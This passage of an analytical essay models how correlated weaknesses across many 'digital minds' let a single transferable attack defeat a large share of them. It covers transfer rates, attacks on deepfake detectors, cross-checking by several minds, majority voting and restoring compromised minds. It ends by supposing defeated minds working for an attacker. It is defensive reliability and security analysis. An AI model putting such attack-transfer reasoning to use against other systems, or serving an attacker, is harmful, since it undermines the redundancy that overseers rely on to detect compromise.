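Suppose versions made by each method fail half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the probability that a version from each fails on the same input is 0.0025, as before. If the methods share half their hard inputs, it is 0.00125. If they share none, the two versions never fail together. For joint failures to be no more common than if the versions failed independently, the methods can share at most 1% of their hard inputs.

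Littlewood and Miller also proved that when a system needs only one working version, designers should, other things being equal, spread the versions as evenly as possible over all available methods. With five versions and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. Littlewood and colleagues caution that a very different method can still make the system worse if its versions are much less reliable, and that the rule doesn't carry over to majority voting.

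In practice, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, though this seems to require very different methods. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written programs for three programming problems with programs from 14 language models. In one problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs made about 43% of the human programs fail, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. For some groups of programs, a human program and an AI program failed together less often than independence predicts.

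The results for another problem were much further from independence. Among programs that failed on an average of one input in 100,000, independent failures would have made pairs fail 100,000 times less often than single programs. Mixed pairs failed only 407 times less often, pairs of human programs 212 times, and pairs of AI programs 119 times. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates at such low failure rates are unreliable, because a single remaining type of fault can dominate them.

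If minds with similar representations find the same inputs hard, convergence would raise the covariance. In the extreme case, θ_A and θ_B become identical and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's, so using two methods has no advantage over using one. Techniques such as DVERGE aim to lower the covariance.

### An attacker who chooses the input

So far, the inputs have arrived by chance. Suppose a random input from the first example goes to a billion minds. There is a 99% chance that none of them fail and a 1% chance that about 500 million do, so the average loss is 5 million. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard will send one of those, and lose nothing by ignoring the rest. The share of the population that a single attack can defeat is therefore

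largest loss = max θ(x)

where the maximum is over every input the attacker could send. Making the average input safer doesn't reduce this share unless it also makes the worst input safer.

Measured transfer rates give an idea of how large the share could be. If attacks built on one mind defeat an average of 20% of the others, at least one of those attacks must defeat 20% or more. Among a billion minds, that is 200 million. One of the two types of attack on deepfake detectors transferred at about this rate. Even at 3%, the lowest rate between networks trained with DVERGE, an attack would defeat 30 million. No one knows whether digital minds would have similar rates.

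The maximum is also a worst case, because attackers have to find the worst input before they can use it. An attacker with only one mind to practice on might never find it, though practicing on many would help, as it did against the deepfake detectors.

An attacker can also use several attacks. The table assumes that each attack defeats the given share of the minds still working, regardless of the earlier attacks.

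| Share defeated by each attack | Minds lost to one attack, out of a billion | Attacks needed to defeat 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 million | 4 |
| 20% | 200 million | 11 |
| 5% | 50 million | 45 |
| 1% | 10 million | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 2,302 |

An attacker would need fewer attacks if each one worked on a different part of the population. If every attack worked on the same fifth of the minds, the attacker could never defeat more than that fifth.

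The number of attacks in the table doesn't depend on population size. Eleven attacks that each defeat 20% of minds will defeat about 90% of them, whether there are a thousand or a billion. If no attack worked on more than one mind, defeating 90% of a billion would take 900 million attacks. Partial diversity provides almost none of that protection, though 230 attacks are still much harder to prepare than one.

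Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, illustrate the same contrast with computer servers. If every server has its own strong password, guessing the passwords of N servers takes about N times as much effort as guessing one. If the attacker instead finds a back door in software that all the servers run, the extra servers add almost no protection. They also recommend measuring a defense separately against each type of attack, because attackers choose which type to use. An average transfer rate could therefore be reassuringly low even if one type of attack defeats nearly every mind.

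Diversity can make an attack easier if defeating one mind is enough, for example because every mind knows the same secret. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a weakness in any given mind. The attacker then has a 5% chance of getting the secret from ten exact copies, but about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting it from ten minds whose weaknesses are unrelated.

### When partial diversity is enough

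Losing 200 million minds would matter much less if the other 800 million could detect the attack and recover from it. Detection requires only that some minds respond differently. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that used pairs of programs to detect errors, without needing to identify which program was right. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs disagreed, and the aircraft could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

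An owner of digital minds could similarly send each important request to ten randomly chosen minds and stop if any of them disagreed. If the attack works on 20% of the population, the chance that it fools all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. Even if it works on half the population, the chance is only about one in 1,000.

Halting work when the minds disagree works only if stopping is safe. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that stopping would be unsafe for critical functions such as flight control. Minds can also disagree for harmless reasons, and an attacker who fools just one of the ten minds can halt the work.

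If stopping isn't an option, the owner can follow the majority. An attack that works on 20% of the population will work on a majority of three randomly chosen minds about 10% of the time, and on a majority of 11 about 1% of the time. The value of voting therefore depends mainly on whether any attack works on more than half the population, because beyond that point adding voters helps the attacker.

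Recovering from an attack is harder than detecting it. An owner can reload a defeated mind from a clean saved copy, but the same attack will defeat it again unless someone has blocked the attack or fixed the weakness. Replacing the lost minds with copies of the survivors avoids this problem but leaves the population less diverse when the next attack comes.

Suppose an attacker launches a new attack every day that defeats 20% of the working minds, and each night the defenders restore half of all the minds that are down and block that day's attack. The working share never falls below about two-thirds. Without restoration, it would fall to 11% after ten days. If each attack instead defeated 90% of the working minds, the same rate of restoration would leave only about 5% working after each attack. The defenders might not be able to keep up that rate with so few survivors, and they would have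 even more trouble if the defeated minds worked for the attacker instead of lying idle.
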